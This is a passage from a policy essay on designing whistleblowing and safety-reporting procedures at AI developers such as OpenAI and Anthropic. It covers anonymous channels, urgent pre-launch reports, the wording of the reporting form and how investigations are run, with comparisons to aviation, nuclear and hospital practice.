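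An employee shouldn't have to choose permanently between reporting anonymously and giving her name. She can start anonymously and identify herself later, when she has seen how the company responds, but she can't become anonymous again once she has given her name. OpenAI's procedure allows for a later change by letting Compliance ask someone who reported anonymously for a meeting, which they are free to refuse. The form should explain the difference before she begins. It should also let her report confidentially to one named recipient, which many people would probably prefer to either of the other options.

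### How two-way anonymous messaging works

The software behind these systems is simple. In the usual design:

1. The employee opens the reporting site, which an outside vendor runs, and writes her report without creating an account or giving an email address.
2. The site stores the report as a case and shows her a random password, often with a case number.
3. The company's investigator logs in through a separate entrance, reads the report and types questions into the case.
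4. The employee returns with her password, reads the questions and answers them.

The last step is the weak point. The site has no address for her, so it can't notify her that a question is waiting. If she loses the password, nobody can reset it, because the vendor can't distinguish her from a stranger claiming to be her. She would have to file a new report and explain that it belongs with the old one. A good form includes instructions to save the password somewhere other than her work laptop and a time to check back.

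If she later decides to reveal herself, she can also use the password to show that she wrote the report and when. She then has a record of having raised the concern before anything happened to her.

The vendor that runs the reporting channel can withhold an employee's internet address and other technical details from her employer. OpenAI says it can't see this metadata, but that is only an assurance, and the Right to Warn letter asked for verifiable anonymity. An outside security firm could test the system and publish the results.

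Even a perfect reporting site can't hide what happens on the employee's device or network. If she uses a work laptop, the web connection encrypts what she writes, but the company's network can usually still record which site she visited, and monitoring software on the laptop may capture the screen. If one laptop visits the hotline at 3 p.m. and one report arrives at 3:20, the company can probably identify the author without metadata from the vendor. The policy should tell people to use their own device and internet connection, and should forbid anyone to search the company's logs for the author of a report.

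Her writing may also give her away. Colleagues who have read hundreds of her messages may recognise a favourite phrase or the way she lays out an argument. She could ask an AI model to rewrite the report in neutral prose, but using her employer's model through her work account would leave a draft in the company's records.

The hardest problem is a report that only one person could have written. A company can do slightly more about this than promise not to retaliate, though the Anthropic employee who tried the channel conceded that it can do little else. If someone reports a fault in one test, the investigator can request the records of every test for that launch, which looks like a routine check and doesn't point to the only engineer with access to the faulty one. This works for facts in the records, but not when the report is about a conversation between two people.

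### Sending the evidence

An employee who follows the advice to report from her own device still has to get the evidence off her work laptop. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include mishandling restricted data and taking documents outside the company's IT system, "unless protected by law". An engineer who emails herself a test log to upload from home may have committed misconduct in order to report a safety concern. If she uploads it from work instead, she leaves a trace. OpenAI's policy contains no guidance on which she should do, or on whether sending a document to the Integrity Line counts as taking it outside the system.

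An employee who reports a concern can often avoid copying anything. The number of a test run, the title of a document and the time of a meeting are enough for an investigator who has access to the company's systems. The reporting form should ask for these details first and make attachments optional. The investigator needs the right to retrieve records without going through the team that produced them, since a request to that team would reveal the report and give someone the chance to alter or delete the records.

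A pointer to a document will sometimes not be enough, for example when the employee fears that someone will delete the file. The policy should state that submitting a document through the official channel does not breach the company's confidentiality rules. The form itself should include this statement.

### Forty-eight hours before a launch

At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, 48 hours before a company plans to release a model, an engineer notices that one of the safety tests ran on a version from three weeks earlier. The test measures how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company has trained the model further since then, so nobody knows whether the old result still holds.

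Suppose the test takes 18 hours to rerun and the specialists need four more to interpret the results. Somebody then has to order the new test by noon on Wednesday for the company to have an answer before the launch, which leaves the engineer 26 hours instead of 48.

The engineer starts by telling the colleague who ran the test. In a well-run company, he would thank her and run it again, and nobody would file a report. In this case, he asks the manager in charge of the launch, who decides at 2 p.m. that the older version was close enough. The engineer disagrees, finds the reporting form and submits it at 3 p.m.

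At OpenAI, she could easily tell whether her concern qualifies, because the company's examples of safety concerns include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework and gaps in launch processes. But OpenAI sets no deadline for acknowledging or reviewing a safety concern. It aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and provide an update within 30 days. Misconduct includes intentional violations of AI safety policies, so these targets would apply to her report only if she suspected someone of using the old version on purpose. Even then, the acknowledgement could arrive on Thursday afternoon, after the launch. If she had found the problem on a Saturday before a Monday launch, it could arrive on Tuesday.

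At Anthropic, she would first have to decide whether the RSP promised this test on the final version of the model. She could ask informally, but she would have to wait for a reply, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a deadline that would guarantee her an answer by Thursday. Anthropic describes its emergency alerting system as a system for incidents that involve potentially harmful uses of its services, which doesn't cover an outdated test on an unreleased model. Whoever receives an alert might respond anyway, but she can't count on that.

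| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | With an urgent route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the concern qualifies | Minutes, since the policy lists similar examples | Longer if she is unsure what the RSP promises | No check needed |
| Acknowledgement | No deadline for a safety concern; a target of Thursday for misconduct | No published deadline that clearly falls before the launch | Tuesday, 4 p.m. |
| Decision on a new test | No deadline | No published deadline that clearly falls before the launch | Tuesday, 6 p.m. |
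| News of the outcome | An update within 30 days for misconduct; no deadline for a safety concern | Monthly updates if SB 53 covers her and she reports anonymously | Wednesday, 4 p.m. |

SB 53's monthly updates would apply at OpenAI on the same condition. These are all outer limits, and either company could act within minutes if the right person happened to read the report, but the engineer doesn't know whether that will happen. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday she has to choose between relying on the channel and doing something more drastic, such as writing to the chief executive or a regulator, and a 30-day target gives her no reason to wait.

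Ordinary hotlines weren't built for urgent reports. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, people typically reported an incident eight days after it happened, and the company took 28 days to close a case. Cases about product quality and safety took 36 days, and cases about imminent threats took 16. A company can respond to a threat before it closes the case, so these figures don't show that anyone ignored a threat for two weeks. But NAVEX itself cautions that internal reporting systems are not emergency services.

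An urgent route would add a question to the form about when it will be too late to act. If that is less than about three days away, the system pages a person on duty, who must read the report within an hour. That person needs enough technical knowledge to understand the report, and either the authority to order a new test or a direct line to someone who has it. In the example, the person on duty reads the report by 4 p.m., compares the version number in the test log with that of the model about to launch, and confirms the mismatch by 5 p.m. The new test begins at 6 p.m. and finishes at noon on Wednesday, and the company has the result by 4 p.m. that day, with 18 hours to spare.

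The route has to work for anonymous reports too. If the person on duty asks at 4 p.m. which test run the engineer means, and the engineer doesn't log in again until she gets home at 8 p.m., the company loses four hours. The form should require the run number at the start and tell her to check for questions at a set time.

Executives may object that this would let any employee delay any launch. If an unanswered report automatically halted the launch until the company resolved the concern, every employee would have a veto, and someone who simply disliked the product could use it. An automatic pause of a few hours, just long enough for a qualified person to read the report and reply in writing, is much harder to abuse. That person can reply that the launch will go ahead and explain why. The pause would still disrupt a release coordinated with customers and partners, but so would discovering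 that the company had tested the wrong model.

Staffing the route shouldn't be expensive. At the median rate in NAVEX's data, 1.65 reports a year for every 100 employees, a company with 3,000 staff would receive about 50 a year on all subjects, including expenses and harassment, and few would be urgent safety concerns. AI developers already keep engineers on call in case their websites go down, and could add someone to read these reports in the days before a launch.

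## Wording the procedure so that reporting is routine

Suppose an engineer knows that a safety test ran on an old version of the model, but doesn't know whether the result still holds or whether anyone broke a rule. If the reporting form was designed for reporting fraud, she can either accuse the launch manager of something she can't prove or close the form without reporting anything.

An accusation would also start the wrong inquiry. An investigator would have to find out what the manager knew and what the policy required of him, but those findings wouldn't help anyone decide by noon on Wednesday whether to run the test again.

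### Where each company draws the line

OpenAI (2024) contained a single list of violations, which covered AI safety only through breaches of law, regulation or company policy. A doubt about a lawful decision therefore had no obvious place on it. AIWI found it unclear what would trigger an independent investigation under that version. In January 2026, OpenAI added a separate category for safety concerns, which AIWI counts as progress.

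In misconduct cases, OpenAI now has an investigator determine whether someone broke a law or policy. For safety concerns, it checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.

The categories overlap, however. A skipped test could be a safety concern, because it doesn't comply with the Preparedness Framework, or misconduct, if someone skipped it on purpose. To choose a category, an employee has to guess whether it was deliberate.

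California's SB 53 makes the two categories of report harder to separate. It requires a large developer to follow its published framework, and OpenAI treats any violation of an AI safety law as misconduct, intentional or not. If the Preparedness Framework is the one OpenAI publishes to comply with SB 53, every breach of it belongs in both categories. The person who receives a report should categorize it, and should be able to put it in both.

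Anthropic's published reporting policy covers suspected breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), which reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026. The advantage is that an employee can compare what the company promised with what it did, without judging anyone's motives. But she has to check the right version, and the reporting policy doesn't cover dangers that the RSP doesn't address. She could take such a danger to Anthropic's forum for general safety concerns, though the reporting policy's promises may not protect her there.

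### Aviation reports

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

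The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to collect reports of such near misses. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised pilots would be reluctant to trust a system run by the agency that punishes them. The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976.

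NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends it to NASA online or by post.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without the reporter's name, to an organisation with the authority to fix it.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA removes the identifying details and returns the strip with the reporter's name and the date, which serves as proof of filing.
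5. NASA destroys the original, and the reports it has analysed in detail go into a public database without names.

In return for the report, the FAA won't fine the reporter or suspend his certificate if he meets four conditions, though it may still find that he committed a violation. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found him in violation during the previous five years. And he must prove that he sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date he learned or should have learned of it.

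Pilots file reports with NASA so often that filing one is unremarkable. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and an average of 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA says the monthly figure now generally exceeds 10,000, although it was 8,846 in February 2026. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports.

NASA called the 2023 report total a sign of a healthy safety culture and pointed to a 52% rise since 2020, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The 2020 baseline was low because the pandemic had grounded much of the industry, and NASA received slightly more reports in 2019 than in 2023. A high volume of reports shows that people are willing to file, but changes from year to year may reflect how much they fly.

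One alert concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. An airport representative replied that the area met the standards, but that the airport would still repaint and enlarge the "X" on the closed pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. No rule had been broken, and the airport agreed to the changes without anyone having to accuse it of a violation.

NASA's advice to pilots is "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" OpenAI similarly asks staff to report possible misconduct even if they aren't sure it qualifies. It sets a higher bar for safety concerns, asking staff to report those that need further attention and that discussion isn't resolving.

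### Disagreement at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, has a procedure for technical staff who think the agency has made a wrong decision. An employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion against an established position. A separate non-concurrence process covers positions still in draft.

The form is a good model for AI developers because it is about the decision. NRC (2023), the directive that governs differing professional opinions, requires the submitter to:

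- summarise the agency's position and identify the document that contains it;
- explain how her view differs, what could happen if the agency doesn't adopt it, and what it could do instead;
- rate the urgency, safety significance and complexity of the issue as high, medium or low;
- name the people she has already discussed it with and say roughly when, or explain why she couldn't;
- identify the expertise that a reviewer would need.

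The directive advises a dissenting employee to use job titles instead of names and to avoid derogatory statements. Allegations of misconduct go to the agency's inspector general, a separate office. Managers must give her working time to prepare her case and must not count her participation against her in her performance appraisal. The agency will also consider rewarding people whose dissent proves valuable.

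The NRC prefers to settle disagreements informally and normally expects an employee to try that first. Those conversations have no time limit, and nobody has to track them or keep a written record. The form for filing a formal disagreement requires her to list them, which partly fixes this, but only if she files it. If she drops the matter and her manager later treats her badly, she may have no proof that she ever raised it.

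Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the program's two routes produce a total of about ten cases a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said the vast majority of decisions don't require the process. Staff may also have avoided it because it was slow and conspicuous. The agency had reason to consider this possibility, since its 2023 revision took account of a 2018 study on reprisal and the chilling effect on staff who raised concerns.

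The process was slow. The NRC's target for deciding a differing professional opinion was 135 business days, which it didn't always meet. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a report from a think tank that supports advanced reactors, argued that differing views must be heard without consuming disproportionate resources. Congress had already told the agency to keep each disagreement's effect on schedules proportionate to its safety significance.

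In March 2026 the NRC cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days. It now ranks each case by safety significance, checks whether it has already dealt with the issue, and frees assigned staff from their other work. Non-concurrences, which used to take 59 business days, should now take 11 to 15. Two pilot cases took an average of 7.5 days, which is encouraging but is weak evidence of how the agency will handle a difficult case. King said the reviews would remain as thorough as before.

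Respectful wording doesn't guarantee an independent decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Decision Making* describes a dispute over whether a reactor could run for up to 62 days with only one emergency diesel generator available. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) formally opposed the agency's approval. A panel reviewed their objection, but the final decision belonged to the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, a senior manager at the same agency.

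### Hospital errors and just culture

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, found that hospital units with better-rated nurse managers had higher rates of detected medication errors. She had expected better-led teams to make fewer mistakes. The study compared errors in eight units at two hospitals with staff surveys about leadership and teamwork.

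An assistant who didn't know the survey results then observed the units and interviewed their staff. Nurses discussed mistakes openly in some units and expected punishment in others. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably more willing to report mistakes. She had only eight units and no way to count undetected errors, so she couldn't rule out that the better-led units were more careless. The study is still a strong reason not to treat a low number of reports as good news.

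Later research supports the general idea. Frazier and colleagues' *Psychological Safety* (2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and found that people who feel safe taking risks in front of colleagues share more information and do more to learn from mistakes. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021) found that feeling unsafe was more closely linked to keeping quiet, while believing that one could make a difference was more closely linked to speaking up. Careful wording may therefore reduce fear but still produce few reports if staff never see anything change. Neither paper tested the wording of a reporting form, so the case for changing the form rests on inference.

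Hospitals and airlines can't promise that nobody will ever face discipline, so they usually adopt a "just culture", a set of rules for separating honest error from recklessness. In David Marx's version for American health care, managers console someone who makes an honest mistake, coach someone who takes a risky shortcut without recognising the danger, and discipline someone who consciously ignores a serious and unjustifiable risk. The psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether a competent colleague in the same situation might have done the same thing. If so, punishing the individual is unlikely to prevent a repeat.

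The outdated test the engineer found could fit any of Marx's categories. The colleague who ran it may have picked the wrong version from a menu. The testing team may have stopped checking version numbers because the check was tedious. Or the manager may have known that the extra training made the model more dangerous and decided not to look. The engineer can't tell from the test log which of these happened, but she can still report the mismatch and someone else can work out the cause.

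### Where the comparison fails

A pilot who reports to NASA is usually describing a flight he took part in, and he fears a penalty from the FAA. An AI researcher is more often questioning someone else's decision and fears her employer, so a regulator's leniency wouldn't help her. Her employer would have to promise not to punish her, even if her report irritated it.

The aviation bargain does suit the colleague who ran the outdated test. An AI developer could promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes they report within ten days of discovering them. Without that promise, the person who knows most about a mistake has a strong reason to hide it.

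NASA can also keep reporters anonymous because thousands of crews fly similar routes, so an account of a confusing approach still makes sense after NASA removes the names and dates. An AI developer launches a few important models a year, and an account of a test may be useless without the model, the date or the team. Destroying the original report would also hurt an AI employee, who may need it to prove what she reported. It would be better to copy NASA's practice of returning a strip to the reporter, which leaves the proof with her.

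NRC staff work for a regulator that doesn't sell the reactors it reviews, and career federal employees have traditionally had more protection against dismissal than at-will employees. NRC staff can also base their arguments on decades of operating experience. Nurses can usually check a dose against a prescription, but AI researchers often disagree about what a safe result would look like, so a developer should expect more reports to end in honest disagreement than a hospital would.

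### How routine wording can remove rights

A company can make reporting feel routine by removing commitments that make a report effective. OpenAI states that its review of a safety concern "is not considered a formal investigation", and its time targets apply only to misconduct. The ban on retaliation covers both categories, but an employee who raises a safety concern gets a less definite process than one who reports misconduct.

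OpenAI also asks employees who disagree with a decision to "pause and reflect" on whether it had good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. If it did, OpenAI tells them, disagreement alone doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. This is sensible advice for close calls, but a decision can meet all of those conditions and still be dangerous. Honest, thoughtful people can debate a test result for an hour without noticing that it came from the wrong version of the model. OpenAI does go on to say that staff should raise safety concerns about a decision, but an anxious employee may stop reading at the request to reflect.

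The company has good reasons for a separate process. It says that evaluating a safety concern requires a lot of context, which the people doing the work are most likely to have. It also points out that people can disagree about safety in good faith, so it can't promise to satisfy everyone who objects. OpenAI called rigorous debate about AI essential to making it safe when it announced the policy. Colleagues would debate less freely if every objection led to interviews and a search for someone to blame.

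These are reasons not to treat the concern as an accusation, but they don't explain why it has no deadline or why the engineer should have no way to challenge the result. She needs a deadline more than someone who reports a false expense claim does. AIWI found no information about appeals in the policy.

Under Anthropic's policy, an informal conversation doesn't count as a report. This is useful for an employee who only wants to know whether the RSP requires a certain test, since she can ask without starting a case. According to AIWI, Anthropic stated in the version of the policy published in December 2025 that it considers raising RSP concerns internally to be legally protected against retaliation, but AIWI couldn't tell which law Anthropic had in mind. If a manager holds an informal question against an employee, she can't be sure whether she had raised a concern or only had a conversation.

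A company can't take away statutory rights by choosing different labels. Under SB 53, protection depends on who the employee is, what she believes and whom she tells, and she doesn't have to call her message a report. The law also requires monthly updates on an "investigation", and a developer would have a weak argument for withholding them because it calls the process a review, since the updates exist to keep the person who reported anonymously informed. But many safety concerns fall outside the statute, and what the employee gets then depends on the company's own wording.

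### Protecting any written concern

A simple remedy is to base protection on a message's content. The policy could state: "We will not retaliate against you for sending a question, doubt or objection about safety to anyone here responsible for the work, or to any reporting channel. You don't have to call it a report."

An engineer who asks the launch team on Slack why a test used an old version may not think of her question as a concern. Under the proposed rule, she would be protected as soon as she sent the message, which would also prove the date.

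The rule is less helpful to someone who objects aloud in a meeting. A company could let her send a short note afterwards, such as "I said today that I thought we should rerun the test", with her protection starting when she spoke. Managers should accept the note without treating it as a threat. If she doesn't write one, the ban on retaliation should still apply.

A more serious objection is that the rule would cover too many messages. Researchers at an AI developer question one another's tests all day, and a company that had to acknowledge and investigate every such message would do little else. Managers might also ask people not to put their doubts in writing. The rule should therefore protect an employee who sends such a message without automatically requiring an investigation. Deadlines for a reply would begin when she uses a reporting channel or asks in writing for a formal answer. She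 should be able to do that by forwarding the original message, so that she doesn't have to rewrite her concern in more official language.

An employee who expects to lose her job might also write a few safety concerns to protect herself. The rule forbids only punishment for raising a concern, so a manager who had already documented poor performance could still dismiss her for it. The rule would make some dismissals slower and more contentious, but limiting protection to people who use the correct form would leave out the many employees who first raise a problem in the course of their ordinary work.

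OpenAI is already close to this rule. It says safety concerns are often best raised in normal business discussions, and it forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. It could add a sentence confirming that a message in those discussions counts as raising a concern. Anthropic would have to change more. It would keep its distinction between conversations and reports for setting deadlines, but drop it for deciding who is protected from retaliation.

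### Explaining good faith

The term "good faith" puts people off because it sounds like a test of character. An employee who is angry with her manager may assume she fails it. OpenAI's current definition requires only a reasonable belief, but it omits the earlier version's assurance about concerns that prove unsubstantiated. The legal meaning may be the same without that assurance, but reading it would help someone who is deciding whether to submit a report.

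A clearer version would be: "We protect you if you have a reason to think your concern may be right, even if you turn out to be wrong. It doesn't matter whether you like the people involved. You lose this protection only if you know that what you are telling us is false."

Requirements about tone need similar care. OpenAI expects concerns to be raised "thoughtfully, constructively, and in a timely way", and its definition of retaliation excludes honest feedback. A manager could use both provisions to justify marking an employee down for raising her concern unconstructively. The company can encourage courtesy in its training, but the policy should state that an employee doesn't lose protection because her report is late, clumsily worded or irritated in tone.

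### Rewriting the form and the report

Suppose the engineer's company uses a form designed for reporting fraud. The left column below lists its questions, and the right column replaces them with questions that someone with only a doubt could answer.

| Accusatory form | Routine form |
|---|---|
| Who committed the violation? | Which model, test or decision is this about? Give run numbers or document titles if you can. |
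| Which law or policy did this person violate? | What could go wrong? Mention a rule if you know of one, but you don't need to. |
| What evidence do you have? | What did you see or hear yourself, and what are you unsure about? |
| When did the violation occur? | When did this happen, and when will it be too late to act? |
| List all witnesses. | Who did the work, who made the decision and who else knows about it? Job titles are enough. |
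| Have you reported this person before? | Whom have you told, when, and what did they reply? |
| I certify that this statement is true. | I have a reason to think this may be right. I understand that I may be wrong. |

The routine form also needs an optional final question: "Did you see or hear anything that suggests someone hid or falsified information?" Without it, the form would make deliberate misconduct harder to report. If the engineer answers yes, the recipient can open a misconduct case, but a technical specialist should check the test without waiting for that case.

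On the accusatory form, she might write:

> I am reporting the launch manager, Daniel Reyes, for violating our safety policy. He knowingly approved the release of a model that nobody has tested for biological weapons risk. He is covering this up because he cares more about the launch date than about safety. Rohan Shah ran the test and went along with it.

Most of this is a guess. Somebody did test the model, but on an older version. The engineer doesn't know what Reyes understood, and she has no evidence of a cover-up. She has also accused Shah, who took the problem to Reyes as soon as she told him. The report contains no run number, version or deadline, so an investigator would have to write back for these details before starting.

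On the routine form, the same engineer could write:

> The log for run 4417, the biological weapons test for Thursday's 10 a.m. launch, shows that the test used version 2.3 of the model, from three weeks ago. The launch checklist shows that we plan to release version 2.6, which has had further training. I don't know whether the old result still holds, or whether our safety framework requires a test on the final version. I noticed this at 10 a.m. today, Tuesday, and told the engineer who ran the test. He asked the launch manager, who decided at 2 p.m. that version 2.3 was close enough. I haven't seen the manager's reasons in writing. A new test takes 18 hours and the specialists need about four more to interpret it, so someone would have to order it by noon on Wednesday. I'd like someone who knows this test to decide whether we need to run it again, and to tell me why. I have no evidence that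 anyone hid or falsified anything.

The second report is longer, but a specialist can check its central claim in minutes by comparing two version numbers. The investigator can still identify everyone involved from the names in the run log and launch records. If the manager turns out to have known the result was unreliable, the report shows when he made his decision and what evidence existed at the time. If he had a good reason, he can explain it without first defending himself against a charge of covering up a weapons risk.

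## Receiving, investigating and answering a report

Even a clear report will achieve little if the manager who approved the launch is the first to open it, or if nobody has to tell the engineer what the company found.

Two general standards describe how an organisation should handle a report. ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021) divides the work into receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding. ISO reviewed the standard in 2026 and kept it in force, but its guidelines are voluntary. *Internal whistleblowing systems* (Terracol, 2022) sets out the principles of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. They go further than the EU's Whistleblowing Directive in several places. Both standards define wrongdoing to include acts and omissions that can cause harm, so a report about an outdated weapons test would go through the same steps as one about a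 bribe.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles, among other standards, and made 13 recommendations. In January 2026, AIWI found that OpenAI's new policy met eight of them at least in part, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI had given its Compliance team a central role, created a category for safety concerns and set deadlines for replies. But AIWI found nothing on appeals and no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with an outcome. It also couldn't tell how independent Compliance is from the legal department, HR and executives.

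The eight recommendations out of 13 include some that OpenAI met only partly, so the count shouldn't be read as a score of 62%. AIWI called its assessment preliminary and based it on the document alone. OpenAI may allow appeals that the policy doesn't mention, and it may miss deadlines that the policy contains. The company told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so the count doesn't measure AIWI's influence.

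### Receipt

A company has to choose whether reports go to one recipient or several. If only one office receives reports, fewer people learn the reporting person's name and every case ends up in the same log. Having several recipients lets her avoid someone she distrusts. OpenAI accepts reports of misconduct through managers, HR and other routes. Anthropic promises staff a choice between its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer.

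A company can get most of both benefits if it allows several recipients but requires each to enter the report in a single restricted log on the same day. OpenAI expects managers to escalate concerns promptly, but its policy sets no time limit and doesn't require managers to record them. Terracol recommends training managers to receive reports because they are the people staff most naturally go to. She also recommends warning staff that a manager may be less impartial than the designated office and less able to protect their identity.

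Besides confirming receipt, an acknowledgement should tell the reporting person how to add evidence, when to expect questions and when she will hear what the company is doing, as it does under Terracol's principles. Software can send this within seconds, so a company could meet OpenAI's target of two business days before anyone had read the report. A deadline for a qualified person to read the report would be more useful.

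That person must then triage the report, which ISO describes as categorising it, setting its priority, assigning it and taking any preliminary measures. ISO suggests considering the likelihood and severity of the harm. An AI developer should also consider how much time is left to prevent it. Preliminary measures could include copying the test logs so that nobody can alter them, which the company can do before it knows whether anyone is at fault.

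### The conflict check

Under its policy, OpenAI confirms that there are no conflicts of interest before it assigns a report of misconduct. The policy doesn't define a conflict or name anyone to handle a complaint about Compliance itself. Terracol recommends a separate procedure for reports about the office that normally receives them.

The check also comes too late if the wrong person has already read the report. The form could include the question "Is there anyone who should not see this?" and the software could send the report to someone the employee hasn't named. But an employee might use that question to exclude every expert who disagrees with her. The company should therefore keep the people she names from controlling the case but let the investigator interview them.

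An executive who controls the investigation of a complaint about his own decision can influence the outcome without falsifying anything. He can define the question narrowly, choose an investigator whose pay he sets, or schedule the interviews for the week after a disputed launch. Each choice may look reasonable on its own, and he may sincerely believe that he is being fair.

The legal department has a different conflict, because its client is the company. This causes little trouble in an ordinary fraud case, where the company and the reporting person both want the thief caught. But if someone correctly reports that the company released a dangerous model without a valid test, a clear written finding could help people sue the company. The lawyers overseeing the investigation would also have to defend the company in those lawsuits, and perhaps against a retaliation claim from the person who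 reported it.

In the United States, attorney-client privilege usually lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court if their purpose was to obtain legal advice. The privilege belongs to the company, even when the communication is an interview with one of its employees. AIWI points out that OpenAI does not rule out claiming privilege over discussions about reports and investigations. An employee who sues might therefore never see a memo in which the investigator agreed with her. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so she could still testify about what she saw and try to obtain evidence such as test logs.

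Lawyers can help an investigation because they know how to interview witnesses and preserve evidence, and they can recognise when the law requires the company to notify a regulator. People may also speak more candidly if they expect the conversation to stay private. It would be sensible for someone outside the legal department to run the case and take legal advice when necessary. That person should keep the report, the dates, the technical findings and the outcome in an ordinary record, separate from the legal advice. The company's lawyers may dislike this because an opponent could obtain the record, but if the company handled the report well, the record would also be its best evidence of that.

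### Assignment to Compliance or to the RSO

At OpenAI, Compliance oversees all reports. Credible misconduct allegations are typically investigated by Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security, often with help from HR. Compliance reviews safety concerns with subject-matter experts, though AIWI couldn't tell whether these experts are internal. OpenAI designates Compliance as its "impartial function" under EU law.

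Compliance staff don't train models, so they are unlikely to be judging their own work. But they are unlikely to know whether three weeks of further training could make a model more useful to someone building a biological weapon. They have to ask an expert, who may have designed the test or approved the launch that the report is about.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, oversees the resources for the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and interprets its requirements. The RSO should therefore understand a report about a skipped test immediately and have enough authority to act on it. But the report may be about a launch that the RSO approved, and the RSO could close the case by deciding that the RSP never required the test.

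Anthropic has partly addressed this. The RSP lets staff choose another executive and, if a report concerns the RSO's conduct, requires at least one recipient to be a board member. In the version of the reporting policy that AIWI read in December 2025, such reports went to the company's president. The newer rule is an improvement only if the board member is independent of management. The RSP doesn't require that, and it doesn't expressly prevent the RSO from being one of the other recipients.

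An employee may not realise that she is reporting the RSO. The engineer with the outdated test thinks that she has found a mistake by the testing team. If the RSO relied on that test to approve the launch, her report also casts doubt on the RSO's decision, but she has no reason to send it to the other recipient. The company should therefore be responsible for checking who approved the decision and rerouting the report. The other recipient may not be neutral either, since an executive who doesn't report to the RSO may still report to a chief executive who wants the launch to go ahead.

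Terracol prefers that the officer in charge of reports at a larger organisation not be an executive or board member, and not manage any other employees. OpenAI's arrangement is probably closer to this than Anthropic's. However, OpenAI's policy doesn't specify who the head of Compliance reports to, and a compliance team that reports to the general counsel may have the same conflict as the legal department.

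The companies have a good argument for using reviewers who understand the technology and already work there. An outsider might spend a week learning how a test works, which is too long for the engineer with 48 hours before a launch, and still mistake a harmless change for a dangerous one. But compliance could control the case and get a signed opinion from a specialist who had no part in the test or the launch. If every specialist in the company was involved, compliance could bring in an outside expert under a confidentiality agreement.

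### Fact-finding

The investigator should begin by writing down the question the investigation needs to answer. Terracol calls for terms of reference that set out the investigation's scope, methods and required skills. For the engineer's report, a useful question would be whether the result for version 2.3 of the model still holds for version 2.6. An investigator who asked only whether the launch manager had completed the checklist might answer yes without finding out whether the model was dangerous.

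OpenAI's investigators gather documents and interview the people involved. They should collect the documents before the interviews, so that nobody can alter them or prepare a story to fit them. Anyone under suspicion should be able to respond. Terracol adds that they are entitled to a presumption of innocence, but not to information that would reveal who made the report.

A company must also decide how formal the inquiry should be. ISO defines an investigation as a systematic, independent and documented way of establishing facts. This takes time, and colleagues may treat it as an accusation. OpenAI's lighter review of safety concerns avoids that and is probably quicker, but its published description doesn't require a written record or an independent reviewer. The company could keep the informal tone and add both. If the reviewer then found signs that someone had concealed a result, the case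 could become a formal investigation without starting over.

The people who investigate leaks should not handle safety reports. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* described how OpenAI's security team asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones because the company suspected them of leaking information. OpenAI fired them about a week later. The company was investigating the researchers' own conduct, so the case is not evidence of how it investigates concerns that other people raise. But Security is one of the teams that may lead the investigation of a report, and an employee who has read about the phones may be reluctant to talk to it. Compliance could take her report instead, under a rule against passing what she discloses to anyone investigating a leak.

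### The decision

After an investigation at OpenAI, the investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then reports to the "appropriate manager for alignment" on the outcome and any discipline. It makes sense to involve the manager, who has the authority to change the launch and will have to deal with the consequences. But if "alignment" lets the manager negotiate over the facts, the person with the most to lose from a finding may be able to soften it.

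A company can separate the finding from the remedy by having the investigator sign the finding before the manager responsible for the model sees it. The manager then decides what to do, but must write down his reasons if he rejects the investigator's recommendation. If the investigator found that a test was faulty, for example, the manager could still launch the model, but he couldn't later claim that nobody had told him about the test.

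When someone reports a safety concern, Compliance and its experts may decide that the appropriate people have already dealt with it, or they may take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The first outcome is adequate if an employee complained that her team had been left out of a meeting, but it doesn't help if she complained that everyone in the meeting had relied on the wrong test.

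Anthropic commits to corrective action if it substantiates a report of noncompliance. Terracol recommends correcting any weakness in the organisation's procedures, whether or not the investigation finds wrongdoing. For example, if the testing software lets people accidentally select an old version of a model, the company should fix the software even if nobody broke a rule.

### The reply

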